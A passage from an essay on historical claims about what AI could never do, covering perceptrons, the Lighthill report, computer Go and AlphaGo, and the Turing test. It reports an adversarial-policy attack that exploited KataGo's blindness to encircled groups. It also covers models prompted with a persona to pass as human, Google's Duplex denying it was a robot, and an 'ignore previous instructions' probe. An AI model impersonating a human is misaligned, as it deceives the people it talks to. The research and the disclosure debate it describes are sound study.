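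Growth in American science funding also slowed from about 1965. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before *Perceptrons* came out. Denicoff's office made grants of $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, could spend millions and had already chosen to back symbolic AI. Then the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 restricted military funds to research with direct military relevance. A colleague of Rosenblatt's at Cornell University blamed the amendment for the loss of his remaining grants.

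More funding might not have helped much. Marshall Yovits, who had funded the original perceptron, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the components of the 1960s. A comment on the online essay *The perceptron controversy* attributes this partly to the high cost of silicon at the time. A machine with many parallel connections needs a great deal of it, whereas an ordinary computer reuses one small processor.

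Rosenblatt carried on anyway. His last project was a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, called Tobermory after a talking cat in a short story. He died in a boating accident in 1971. Stephen Grossberg, who had begun his own work on neural networks in the late 1960s, continued through the 1970s and later wrote of the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's hostility. Grossberg was a party to the quarrel, but his complaint is about the years when the book could have done the most damage. The book probably kept new people from entering the field, though it did not drive everyone out. In a later article, Olazaran attributes the official reading of the debate mainly to the rise of symbolic AI, whose supporters by then had the institutions and the grants.

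Minsky and Papert partly intended to discourage neural network research. Minsky told Olazaran that they began working on the theory when researchers in the field were "trying to get money to build bigger machines" that did not seem promising. Papert admitted to some hostility and to wanting to keep funds and energy from going to misleading applications.

Neural networks returned in the 1980s with *back-propagation*, a training method that works backwards from errors in the output to calculate how each weight in earlier layers should change. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are networks with many layers, so the guess that the extension was sterile was badly wrong. Olazaran thinks the passage helped to make the training of hidden layers a recognised challenge. If so, the declared limit did become a target, though very slowly, and although Hawkins and Rosenblatt had identified the same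 problem years earlier.

### Lighthill's explosion

Lighthill was a mathematics professor at Cambridge, famous for his work on fluids. The Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications to fund AI. Researchers at Edinburgh, one of the two main British centres, also wanted an American computer, according to Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, an online edition of the report and the replies to it. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for an independent view. Lighthill spent about two months reading and consulting people including Minsky, McCarthy, Michie and David Levy, who was then four years into his bet.

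In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) divided the field by purpose. He found respectable, if disappointing, progress in automating particular tasks and in using computers to model the brain. He mainly criticized the work meant to connect the two, which he called "Building Robots" and which included programs for chess, conversation and general problem solving. Without that connection, he argued, AI was not really a single subject.

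Lighthill blamed the failures largely on the *combinatorial explosion*. As a program stores more facts, the number of ways to combine them grows far faster. Ten facts yield 252 different groups of five, but a hundred yield about 75 million. Even a faster computer is soon overwhelmed. He wrote that programs avoided this problem only when their makers put in detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject, as in one that worked out chemical structures from laboratory data. Such programs lacked the generality that the bridging research had promised.

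Lighthill tested this against the most impressive counterexample he knew, a program by Terry Winograd at MIT that discussed coloured blocks on an imaginary table in ordinary English. He praised it warmly, but noted that a large computer could only just keep up a slow conversation about the blocks. He concluded that the combinatorial explosion would prevent anyone from extending the method to a much wider subject.

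The argument is strong against programs that try every combination but much weaker against general systems, because a machine might learn from experience which combinations are worth considering. Lighthill did discuss learning, but he judged it by the programs of the day, which could learn to recognise hardly more than the ten spoken digits. To his credit, he included a date, reporting a general view that nobody should expect highly general learning systems in the twentieth century, and none arrived. Like Dreyfus, he was also answering optimists. Scientists had written to him that machines might have all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000.

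### The debate and the lost decade

The council published the report in early 1973 with several replies. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that the work Lighthill dismissed was basic research with its own aim, finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and that the other two areas could hardly flourish without it. McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, observed that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to no specific papers. In June the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London between Lighthill on one side and Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory on the other. Michie and McCarthy had both bet against Levy, but a bet could not settle this dispute, because no demonstration that evening could have shown whether a line of research deserved support.

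Chilton Computing describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade among British academics and at the council. Research continued, but no one tried again to set up a major programme until September 1982, when a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems" led the government to include AI in its Alvey Programme. The revival thus began with programs that rely on detailed knowledge, roughly the approach Lighthill had said could work.

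Lighthill's share of the damage is less certain. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, went through Lighthill's papers and found that the council had given him a preliminary steer, although the report was supposed to be independent. Agar traces the criticism of AI to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council seems to have been worried about costs. Agar also quotes the sociologist James Fleck, who wrote that AI's publicity and light teaching duties annoyed other departments. A different reviewer might have been kinder, but the council already had reasons to hesitate, and Lighthill gave it a respectable argument for doing so.

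American robotics projects, including Shakey, also lost funding in the 1970s. The Mansfield Amendment probably explains this better than Lighthill's report, which Olazaran connects with the cuts, because the amendment came first and applied directly to the Pentagon. Rosen and Nilsson, who had moved from neural networks to robotics a few years before, both wrote to Flowers in the months after the report was published.

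Lighthill came close to describing how his forecast might fulfil itself. He expected bridging research to lose prestige and then funding over the next 25 years, and he acknowledged that the decisions of the body he was writing for could substantially influence what happened in Britain. Like the prophets Merton described, he later claimed to have been right, telling an interviewer in 1986 that the development of AI had been "very much as I forecast".

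### Who could answer the sceptics

A declared impossibility does more harm when the people who believe it control the budget, because they can refuse to fund the experiment that might refute it. Greenblatt needed no new money to write Mac Hack. Rosenblatt did need money, because his last perceptron filled a large room, and the robot builders at Edinburgh depended on the council that had commissioned the Lighthill report.

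It also matters who makes the claim. Dreyfus was a philosopher, and AI researchers were happy to see him lose at chess. Minsky had built his career in AI and had worked on neural networks himself, so a student choosing a thesis topic had good reason to trust his judgement. The theorems made that judgement look proven, and few readers would have checked how much of it they actually proved. Lighthill had no theorem, but he wrote that he had noticed the combinatorial explosion "as a mathematician", which probably gave his two-month survey more authority than it deserved.

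Researchers also had nothing to win by overcoming these limits. A chess programmer who lost to Levy could return with a better program, and everyone could see how far there was still to go. The judgment "sterile" in *Perceptrons* set no such test. XOR might have served as one, since it is exact, tiny and easy to check, but nobody offered a prize for a network that could learn it. Nor did any company expect to sell computers by building a machine that could tell whether a drawing was in one piece. Chess did have commercial appeal. Long before IBM took up the game, Lighthill wrote that the big computer manufacturers had an interest in beating an able player because it would help them sell machines.

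## Go: a century predicted, nineteen years taken

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, people who wanted an example of a game computers could not play turned from chess to Go, which originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and can remove enemy stones by completely surrounding them. That July, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted Piet Hut as saying, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and maybe longer, but a computer did it in less than nineteen.

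Tech Insider (2016) credited the forecast to "AI experts", but the only person it quoted for the hundred-year estimate was Hut, an astrophysicist and fan of the game. The programmers in the 1997 article gave no dates. One of them, David Fotland, who had written The Many Faces of Go, among the strongest programs of the time, said that brute-force searching was "completely and utterly worthless for Go". He was dismissing one method, not predicting how soon someone might find a better one.

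People close to computer Go were generally less pessimistic than Hut. In 1998, computer-go.info's *Million-dollar prize on offer* gave programs little chance of matching young professionals for at least ten years. When the programmer Darren Cook asked people in 1997 when a program would reach 1-dan, the first of the expert amateur ranks, the Dutch player John Tromp found the answers too optimistic. According to computer-go.info, Tromp offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match before 2011, and Cook accepted. Tromp won the bet at the end of 2010 but lost a rematch to a different program just over a year later. David Levy, who had won a similar bet on chess, thought humans would stay ahead of programs at Go until about 2035. He admitted his mistake in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* and noted that he had not bet on this prediction.

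### Too many moves and no way to keep score

Fotland had good reasons for dismissing brute force. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn, and a Go player about 200. That gives some 1.5 million possible four-move sequences in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. The New York Times calculated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to choose a single Go move by looking fourteen moves ahead, even after discarding most of the possibilities.

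The other problem was judging who is winning, and a faster computer would not have solved it. Chess programs can estimate this by adding up the values of the pieces, but all Go stones are alike, and one well-placed stone can turn a large territory into a large loss. Strong players look at a group of stones and sense whether it is "alive", meaning that the opponent can never capture it, or "dead", but often they cannot explain how they know. Levy based his forecast of 2035 on this problem because he did not see how programmers could code a judgment that experts could not explain.

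Fotland wrote a Go program anyway. It used about 1,100 patterns and some 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group, to cut the 200 possible moves to five or ten, much as Greenblatt's plausible-move generator had done for chess. The program was still weak, and Hut thought, probably correctly, that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat any existing program after a few months.

### A million dollars that nobody won

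In the 1990s, a large cash prize was not enough to produce a Go program that could beat the best human players. The Ing Foundation in Taiwan had been running an annual contest for Go programs since the mid-1980s, with a top prize of 40 million Taiwanese dollars (between $1 million and $1.6 million, depending on the exchange rate).

Accounts of the terms differ. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* says the winning program would play trainee professionals for the top prize, while Fotland's site, Smart Games, says it had to beat a top professional in a best-of-seven match. Fotland competed for the prize and reproduces the full table of awards, so his version is probably the better one. In both versions, a program first had to beat young players with a *handicap* of free stones at the start, and then with fewer and fewer stones. By 1997 the best program still needed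 eleven stones.

The top prize expired in 2000. That November, a Chinese program called Wulu won the contest, then lost all three of its games against local youngsters even with nine free stones, according to computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships*. Sources disagree about whether the contest ended that year or the next.

The contest did keep people working, and by then several of the leading programs had full-time programmers. But most of the games were between programs, which rewarded some tactics that a competent person would have countered easily. Fotland noted that three crucial games in 2000 were decided when one program kept making hopeless invasions of its opponent's territory until the opponent failed to answer. Go4++, from Britain, won by doing this for 90 moves after the game was effectively over.

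### Learning from random games

Until 2006, faster processors had hardly helped the best Go programs. That year Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a method now known as *Monte Carlo tree search*, and a French team developed something very similar at about the same time. The method avoids having to judge a position. In its simplest form, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many times. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) gives the example of one move that leads to a win in 73% of these random games and another that does so in 54%. The first is probably better, and the comparison requires no knowledge of Go beyond the rules.

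It would be wasteful to spend equal time on every move, so the program keeps a tree of the moves it has tried and extends the promising branches. A standard rule gives each move the score

*w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of simulated games that began with the move, *w* is how many of them it won, *N* is the number of simulated games from the position as a whole, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried. Suppose one move has won 7 games out of 10 and another 65 out of 100. With *c* set to 1, the first scores about 1.39 and the second about 0.87, so the program tries the first again. If it had to stop and play at that moment, though, it would choose the second, because 7 out of 10 may just be luck.

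Faster computers helped, and programs improved quickly. In 2008, MoGo beat a professional after starting with nine free stones. Another program, Zen, did it with four in 2012 and three in 2013. A straight line through such results reaches an even game in about 2015 or 2016, which is when a program first beat professionals without a handicap. But the handicap games were exhibitions, and it isn't clear how hard the professionals were trying. In even games, the leading programs lost matches in 2014 and 2015 to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a German amateur.

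In 2014, a *Wired* reporter asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, how long it would take a program to win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he answered, adding that he did not like to make predictions. His estimate was reasonable at the time. *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post that quotes the article, also includes a 2007 forecast by Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of Deep Blue. Hsu gave a similar estimate and was nearly right about the date, but he expected alpha-beta search to succeed and thought Monte Carlo methods would not play a significant part.

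### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks with many layers, the kind that Minsky and Papert had guessed would be sterile. In *AlphaGo* (2016), David Silver, who led the research, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, describe how the networks work.

The *policy network* estimates how likely each move in a position is to be a good one. DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves from games between strong human players until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time, up from a previous record of 44%. It then played thousands of games against other versions of itself, and this trial-and-error training, called *reinforcement learning*, strengthened whatever led to wins. The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. According to DeepMind's *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, it learned this from 30 million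 games of self-play, in a week on 50 graphics processors.

During a game, AlphaGo searched a tree of possible moves. The policy network steered it toward plausible ones, which reduced the number it had to consider at each step. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo judged the position partly by quickly playing the game out to the end and partly with the value network, which reduced how far ahead it had to look. It passed the result back up the tree, repeated the process many times, and chose the move that had performed best.

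Fotland's program had also narrowed the choice of moves, but with rules he wrote by hand. Reliably judging who was winning was newer. Silver and Hassabis say that people had believed this was impossible, though they don't say who. Levy had seen an obstacle in experts' inability to explain their judgement, but this didn't matter because AlphaGo learned from the games instead. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that a programmer would have to either formalise the principles of good strategy or design a program that learns.

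AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against the other leading programs. From 5 to 9 October 2015 it played Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional, behind closed doors in London and won 5–0. Zen lost to Dickhut the same month, which suggests how far ahead AlphaGo was. Martin Müller, who had helped write one of the stronger rival programs, told Business Insider (*A Google AI program just beat a human champion*) that a week earlier he would have said "no way". Fotland and Jonathan Schaeffer, Müller's colleague, still predicted in Scientific American that Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, would beat AlphaGo. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1.

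In a follow-up that the Deccan Herald reprinted, Hut told the writer of the 1997 article that he had been "way off". Fotland's claim about brute force held up. Deep Blue had examined thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did, and AlphaGo's policy network could beat the best earlier programs with no search. The claim survived because Fotland had limited it to one method and given a reason. Hut's prediction of a hundred years would have been right only if nobody had found another method in that time, and he had no way of knowing whether anyone would.

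### An irresistible challenge

Silver and Hassabis seemed to admit in their January 2016 announcement that a declared impossibility had become a target. They wrote that experts thought a program that could beat an elite professional was at least ten years away, and continued, "We saw this as an irresistible challenge!"

On the same day, however, Hassabis (2016) used the same phrase in *AlphaGo* with a different explanation. He wrote that Go's complexity makes it hard for computers "and therefore an irresistible challenge" to AI researchers, and he did not mention the experts' forecast. The two posts share many sentences, so the forecast may only have been a way to tell readers how hard the problem was. Hassabis still used it this way ten years later, when he wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the victory came "a decade before many experts thought possible".

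Silver's history is better evidence than either post. In the *David Silver* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that he discovered Go at university and realised he would never become a master, however many hours he gave it. The alternative was to build something that could play better than he did. He began working on computer Go in about 2003, more than ten years before Coulom's estimate, and wrote his doctoral thesis on applying reinforcement learning to it. The estimate therefore cannot have started the work.

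Silver was also struck that search had beaten the human champions at chess, checkers and Othello, while every approach to Go had failed. He mentioned the expired Ing prize and the child who gave the best program nine free moves and still beat it. He said people felt that progress in Go would mean a giant leap for AI. Hassabis told Byford, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, that Go had been "a bit of a holy grail" for the field, especially since Deep Blue. Both men were speaking after they had succeeded, but Silver's choice of thesis is on record and fits his account.

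Go's reputation for difficulty did attract Silver, and that reputation came mostly from decades of bad programs. Hut described it and added an estimate of a century. The Ing prize may have done more for computer Go after it expired, as proof of how hard the problem was, than it did as an incentive.

Funding and staffing also changed, but only after DeepMind took an interest. Until 1998, nearly every Go program was essentially one person's work. Fifteen members of the AlphaGo team went on stage in Seoul, and more people were involved. Levy wrote that his forecast failed because he had not allowed for Hassabis deciding to take on Go. Long-range forecasts about neglected problems tend to assume that those problems will stay neglected.

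Facebook published a paper on its own Go program in the same month that DeepMind announced AlphaGo. Facebook's program also combined a neural network with tree search, but it was much weaker. With two large companies trying this combination, a program would probably have beaten the best professionals within a few years even if Silver had taken up another game.

### Losing to bad moves

The 1997 article said that a computer's victory over a Go champion would show that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". By 2016 its author no longer thought so. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told him that AlphaGo could not generalise even to games similar to Go with different rules. DeepMind partly answered this objection with AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone, although it had to train separately for each.

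Researchers found a more surprising weakness in Go itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available program that uses methods like AlphaZero's and is stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games, even though ordinary amateurs could beat it. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the program's own groups, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The following year, members of the group tested three defences, and newly trained opponents defeated all of them.

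Nobody could try this on AlphaGo, which DeepMind had retired in 2017. KataGo's mistake with the ring was about life and death, which programmers in 1997 were struggling to teach their machines. Lee Sedol had no reason to test AlphaGo for this weakness in Seoul, because the strategy would be useless against a decent club player. Any person who can beat a champion can also see that a large ring of stones is about to die, so a match against a champion seemed to test both abilities. KataGo could play well enough to beat a champion but could not reliably see that such a ring was in danger.

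## The Turing test: from research goal to prohibited behaviour

The test Alan Turing proposed in 1950 seemed much harder to pass with a weakness like KataGo's, because the questioner could ask about anything. It became the best-known goal in AI, although few laboratories worked on it directly. Passing it requires a machine to pose as a person, which lawmakers had already begun to restrict by the time language models passed a version of the test in 2025.

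### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, the machine's opponent is a man. Most people now describe a simpler version, in which a machine and a person each try to convince an interrogator that they are the human.

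Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He did not say that a machine that did this would have passed. But he did hope to influence what people worked on, since he defended publishing such conjectures on the ground that "they suggest useful lines of research".

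Much of the rest of the paper answers people who thought machines could never think. Under "arguments from various disabilities", Turing describes critics who concede what machines can already do but add that "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He noticed that people seldom gave reasons for these claims, and thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and each good for only one narrow purpose. Hut's estimate of a hundred years for Go came from much the same reasoning.

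Turing did not think it was worth attempting everything that critics said machines could never do. He wrote that a machine might be made to enjoy strawberries and cream, but that trying to do this would be idiotic. He also expected that a successful machine would not impress these critics, because they would think its method "really rather base" once they knew it. Many people reacted to Deep Blue this way.

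One supposed disability of machines was that they cannot make mistakes, so an interrogator could expose a machine by giving it arithmetic problems. Turing replied that a machine built for the game would make errors on purpose. He also described the objection he called "Heads in the Sand", that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we must hope they are impossible. He did not think this needed refuting, but it suggests that some people who call thinking machines impossible partly mean that they must not be built.

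### Bigger springs

Some of AI's pioneers adopted the test as a long-term goal, and a 1993 textbook defined the whole field as the attempt to build a system that could reliably pass it. Hugh Loebner, who made theatre equipment in New York, complained that people discussed the test but "nobody was doing anything about it". He set up an annual prize for the most humanlike program and set aside $100,000 for the first one to pass the full test.

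The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes it from a referee's point of view. The organisers knew that no program could pass in an unrestricted conversation, so they let each contestant choose a single topic and told the ten judges not to use "trickery or guile". Each judge spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. Joseph Weintraub's winning program had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so nonsensical replies fit the topic. Five judges took the program for a person, and three took a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a machine, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much.

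Most of the programs used the same tricks as ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum had written at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA picked out keywords and turned the user's own sentences back into questions. Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program later repeated it, but the rules prohibited this test.

Shieber argued that a prize helps only if its purpose is clear and the task is just beyond current technology. The Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, set up in 1959 and won in 1977, met both conditions. He then imagined a yearly prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. In his example, the first winner has springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the wing in a year, so everyone else builds bigger springs, and after twenty-five years the chairman announces that there has been little progress. The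 organiser of the Loebner contest, which Weintraub won again in 1992, had just said the same about the twenty-five years since ELIZA.

The Ing prize for Go had a similar problem, but Fredkin's chess prize was better timed, because faster computers were already bringing chess programs closer to world championship level.

Hayes and Ford's *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) attacked the goal as well as the contest. To win, a program must hide whatever it does better than people and copy what they do badly, so researchers would end up building "an artificial con artist". Hayes and Ford compared this to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They also complained that the test cannot measure partial progress and that it made people see useful, specialised programs as failures.

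The test probably did not misdirect much research. Hayes and Ford themselves thought that nobody who declared it an immediate goal would be taken seriously, and Shieber noted that few entrants came from AI research. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, said that passing the test took "too much Disney and not enough science". According to Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003), he proposed technical rounds, such as working out what pronouns refer to, and resigned when Loebner refused. Minsky sponsored a mock prize for getting the real one revoked. Salon's less flattering explanation was that researchers had promised conversation, failed to produce it, and now dismissed it as mimicry. Both explanations are probably partly right.

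The prize did attract hobbyists. One of the best known was Richard Wallace, whose program ALICE chose from a very long list of ready-made answers and did not remember what the user had said a moment before. For people like him, the test was a target. But nobody had won the $100,000 when the contest lapsed after 2019.

### A boy of thirteen

In June 2014 the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that the program Eugene Goostman had passed the test at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges held five-minute typed conversations, each with a person and a machine at the same time, and 33% of them took Goostman for the human. The organisers had set the pass mark at more than 30%.

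That pass mark came from Turing's forecast for the year 2000, which he never proposed as a criterion. The program passed very narrowly, with 33%, or ten of the 30 judges. With nine, it would have scored exactly 30% and failed.

Critics objected even more to the character. Goostman was presented as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) summarised the complaint that this persona excused its odd replies. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, more or less agreed, saying that Goostman could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he did not know everything. Weintraub had used "whimsical conversation" in the same way 23 years earlier. Veselov's team had started work in 2001 and hoped the result would increase interest in chatbots.

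### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The first strong evidence of a pass came from large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of human writing to produce text. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, released results from five-minute conversations. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a longer test.

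The experiment used three parties, as Turing's version had. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, then decided which was the person. In earlier experiments with only two parties, a lenient interrogator could judge everyone human. With three, choosing the machine means rejecting a real person, so a machine indistinguishable from a human should be chosen about half the time.

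The participants were 126 students at the university and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, which gave 1,023 usable games. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages.

Two of the models each played under two sets of instructions. The minimal version told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human, and gave it recent news and other background. The persona version also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts with seven models. They also included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

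| System | Instructions | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta) | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
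| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

The percentages show how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the real people it played against. Jones and Bergen attribute this to interrogators comparing each witness with their own ideas of a person and of an AI. A program can fit an interrogator's idea of a person better than an actual person does.

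ELIZA's 27% with the Prolific group is only a few points below the mark at which Reading had declared success, which suggests that the mark was too low. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

Turing's own forecast also came true, though some 25 years late and with far larger machines. Across both groups, interrogators identified GPT-4.5 correctly 64% of the time even with the minimal instructions, which is below the 70% maximum he predicted. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, which at 16 bits each fill about 6,500 times the storage he allowed.

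Turing expected interrogators to ask about chess, arithmetic and poetry, but only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, or treated ignorance as a sign of humanity. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won partly by making mistakes as a person would, which is roughly what Turing had recommended for arithmetic.

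For the fifteen-minute test, 205 new Prolific participants played 396 games, with nearly three times as many messages per conversation as in the shorter test. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. Again, both language models passed. LLaMa scored 56%, down from 65% with the Prolific group in the shorter test. That group is the fair comparison, although LLaMa's overall score in the shorter test was also about 56%. ELIZA's score fell too. The participants were different and LLaMa's drop could be chance, but extra time may well help an interrogator.

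### Two hours with each candidate

The most famous bet on the Turing test allows extra time, until 2029, for a computer to pass. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on the outcome, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet that no computer would pass by then, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. Like Levy's chess bet, theirs sets a date and a sum, but *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) leaves the detailed procedure to a committee.

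Three judges must each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours, according to the terms quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and do at least as well as two of the three people when the judges rank all four by how human they seem.

Kurzweil stood to gain if Goostman counted as a pass, but he rejected it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the program lacking and expected many dubious claims before a real pass. Jones and Bergen's experiment doesn't settle the bet either, because its longest conversations lasted an eighth of the time the bet requires. Barnett (2020) posed the question on the forecasting site Metaculus as *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. It is still open, and forecasters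 give an 85% chance that a computer will pass on the bet's terms before 2030.

### Whether anyone was aiming at it

The companies that made these models do not seem to have been trying to pass the Turing test. If they had been, the models would presumably have done well without a persona. But GPT-4.5 lost nearly two thirds of its games when told only to convince the interrogator, and Jones and Bergen remark that a model with no prompt at all would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting to being an AI. The two academics were the ones trying to get the models to pass, and they used a persona prompt they had picked as the best of several.

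Companies did want something close to it, though. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as more natural to talk to. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a telephone assistant that said "um" and "uh" while booking appointments, which Google described as part of sounding natural. Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) reports that Duplex claimed Irish heritage and denied being a robot when The New York Times tried it in 2019. But a business that wants smooth phone calls has enough reason to make its software sound human even without Turing's paper.

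Imitating people also takes language models almost no extra work, because a network that has learned to continue any piece of human writing can continue one by a shy teenager. Shieber correctly predicted in 1994 that a breakthrough would come from many small results in basic research, at an unpredictable time, and not from the contest. Without Turing, the models would very probably have had the same ability, but nobody would have thought to score it this way.

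### The red flag

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, wanted to forbid the behaviour ten years before Jones and Bergen measured it. *Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) begins with a retired CIA official recalling that whenever a new James Bond film came out, people rang to ask whether the agency had one of the gadgets and, if not, how long it would take to make one. Walsh then turns to films in which people mistake machines for humans, an idea he did not want copied.

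Walsh's proposed law has two parts. Designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction, even with another machine. It is named after a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of a motor vehicle with a red flag. Parliament dropped that law in 1896. Walsh admits that it was stricter than safety required, partly to benefit the railways, but he still thought the public deserved a warning while it got used to a new technology.

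Walsh's examples included driverless cars, online poker and Apple's assistant Siri, which would "neither confirm nor deny" being a computer when he asked. He answered the objection that all this was premature by arguing that people overestimate what machines can do, so machines would fool them long before being able to act like humans. ELIZA and Goostman are evidence for this. He acknowledged that his law would make Turing tests awkward to run, but expected researchers to move to tests of explicit skills anyway.

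Russell similarly told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that people should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he had argued for a broader right to live in a largely true information environment. Dennett had once chaired the Loebner Prize committee, but *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), his essay for The Atlantic, called for severe penalties for anyone who created an artificial person and passed it off as real.

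Legislators have mostly settled for requiring disclosure. A California law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Since 2024, Utah has required businesses to admit to using AI if a customer asks. New York has required companion chatbots to remind users that they are not human since November 2025, and a California law on such chatbots took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act goes further than the older state laws because its disclosure duty does not depend on a sale, a vote or a question from the user. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty.

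The Stanford group wanted a rule that people could check. Any autonomous AI would have to produce a cryptographic token on demand, showing that it was an AI and which product it was. Jones and Bergen's results strengthen the case for such a rule. Interrogators who knew about language models or often used chatbots were not reliably better at spotting an AI, so people apparently can't rely on experience to protect themselves.

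These rules contradict Turing's proposal less directly than they seem to. He used imitation to measure intelligence, and his interrogator knew about the game, as did everyone in San Diego. The person Duplex telephoned had not agreed to take part in a test. Hayes and Ford thought that a truly humanlike program would be nearly useless. They were half right, because fluent conversation turned out to be very useful, but hardly any of its honest uses require the program to pretend to be a person.

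This has made impersonation fairly easy to restrict. A company can comply by adding a sentence at the start of a conversation, and it keeps the ability it wanted. A ban on the capability itself would have been a much greater burden, since it would have covered much of what language models are for. Breaking a disclosure rule also brings little prestige, and there is no sign that anybody built an impersonator because Walsh or a legislature had objected to one. Fraudsters have their own reasons for using impersonators. Meta has released LLaMa-3.1-405B for anyone to download, and Jones and Bergen published their persona prompt in full, so a person with enough computing power can combine them and leave out the disclosure.

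## Benchmarks and lists of what AI cannot yet do

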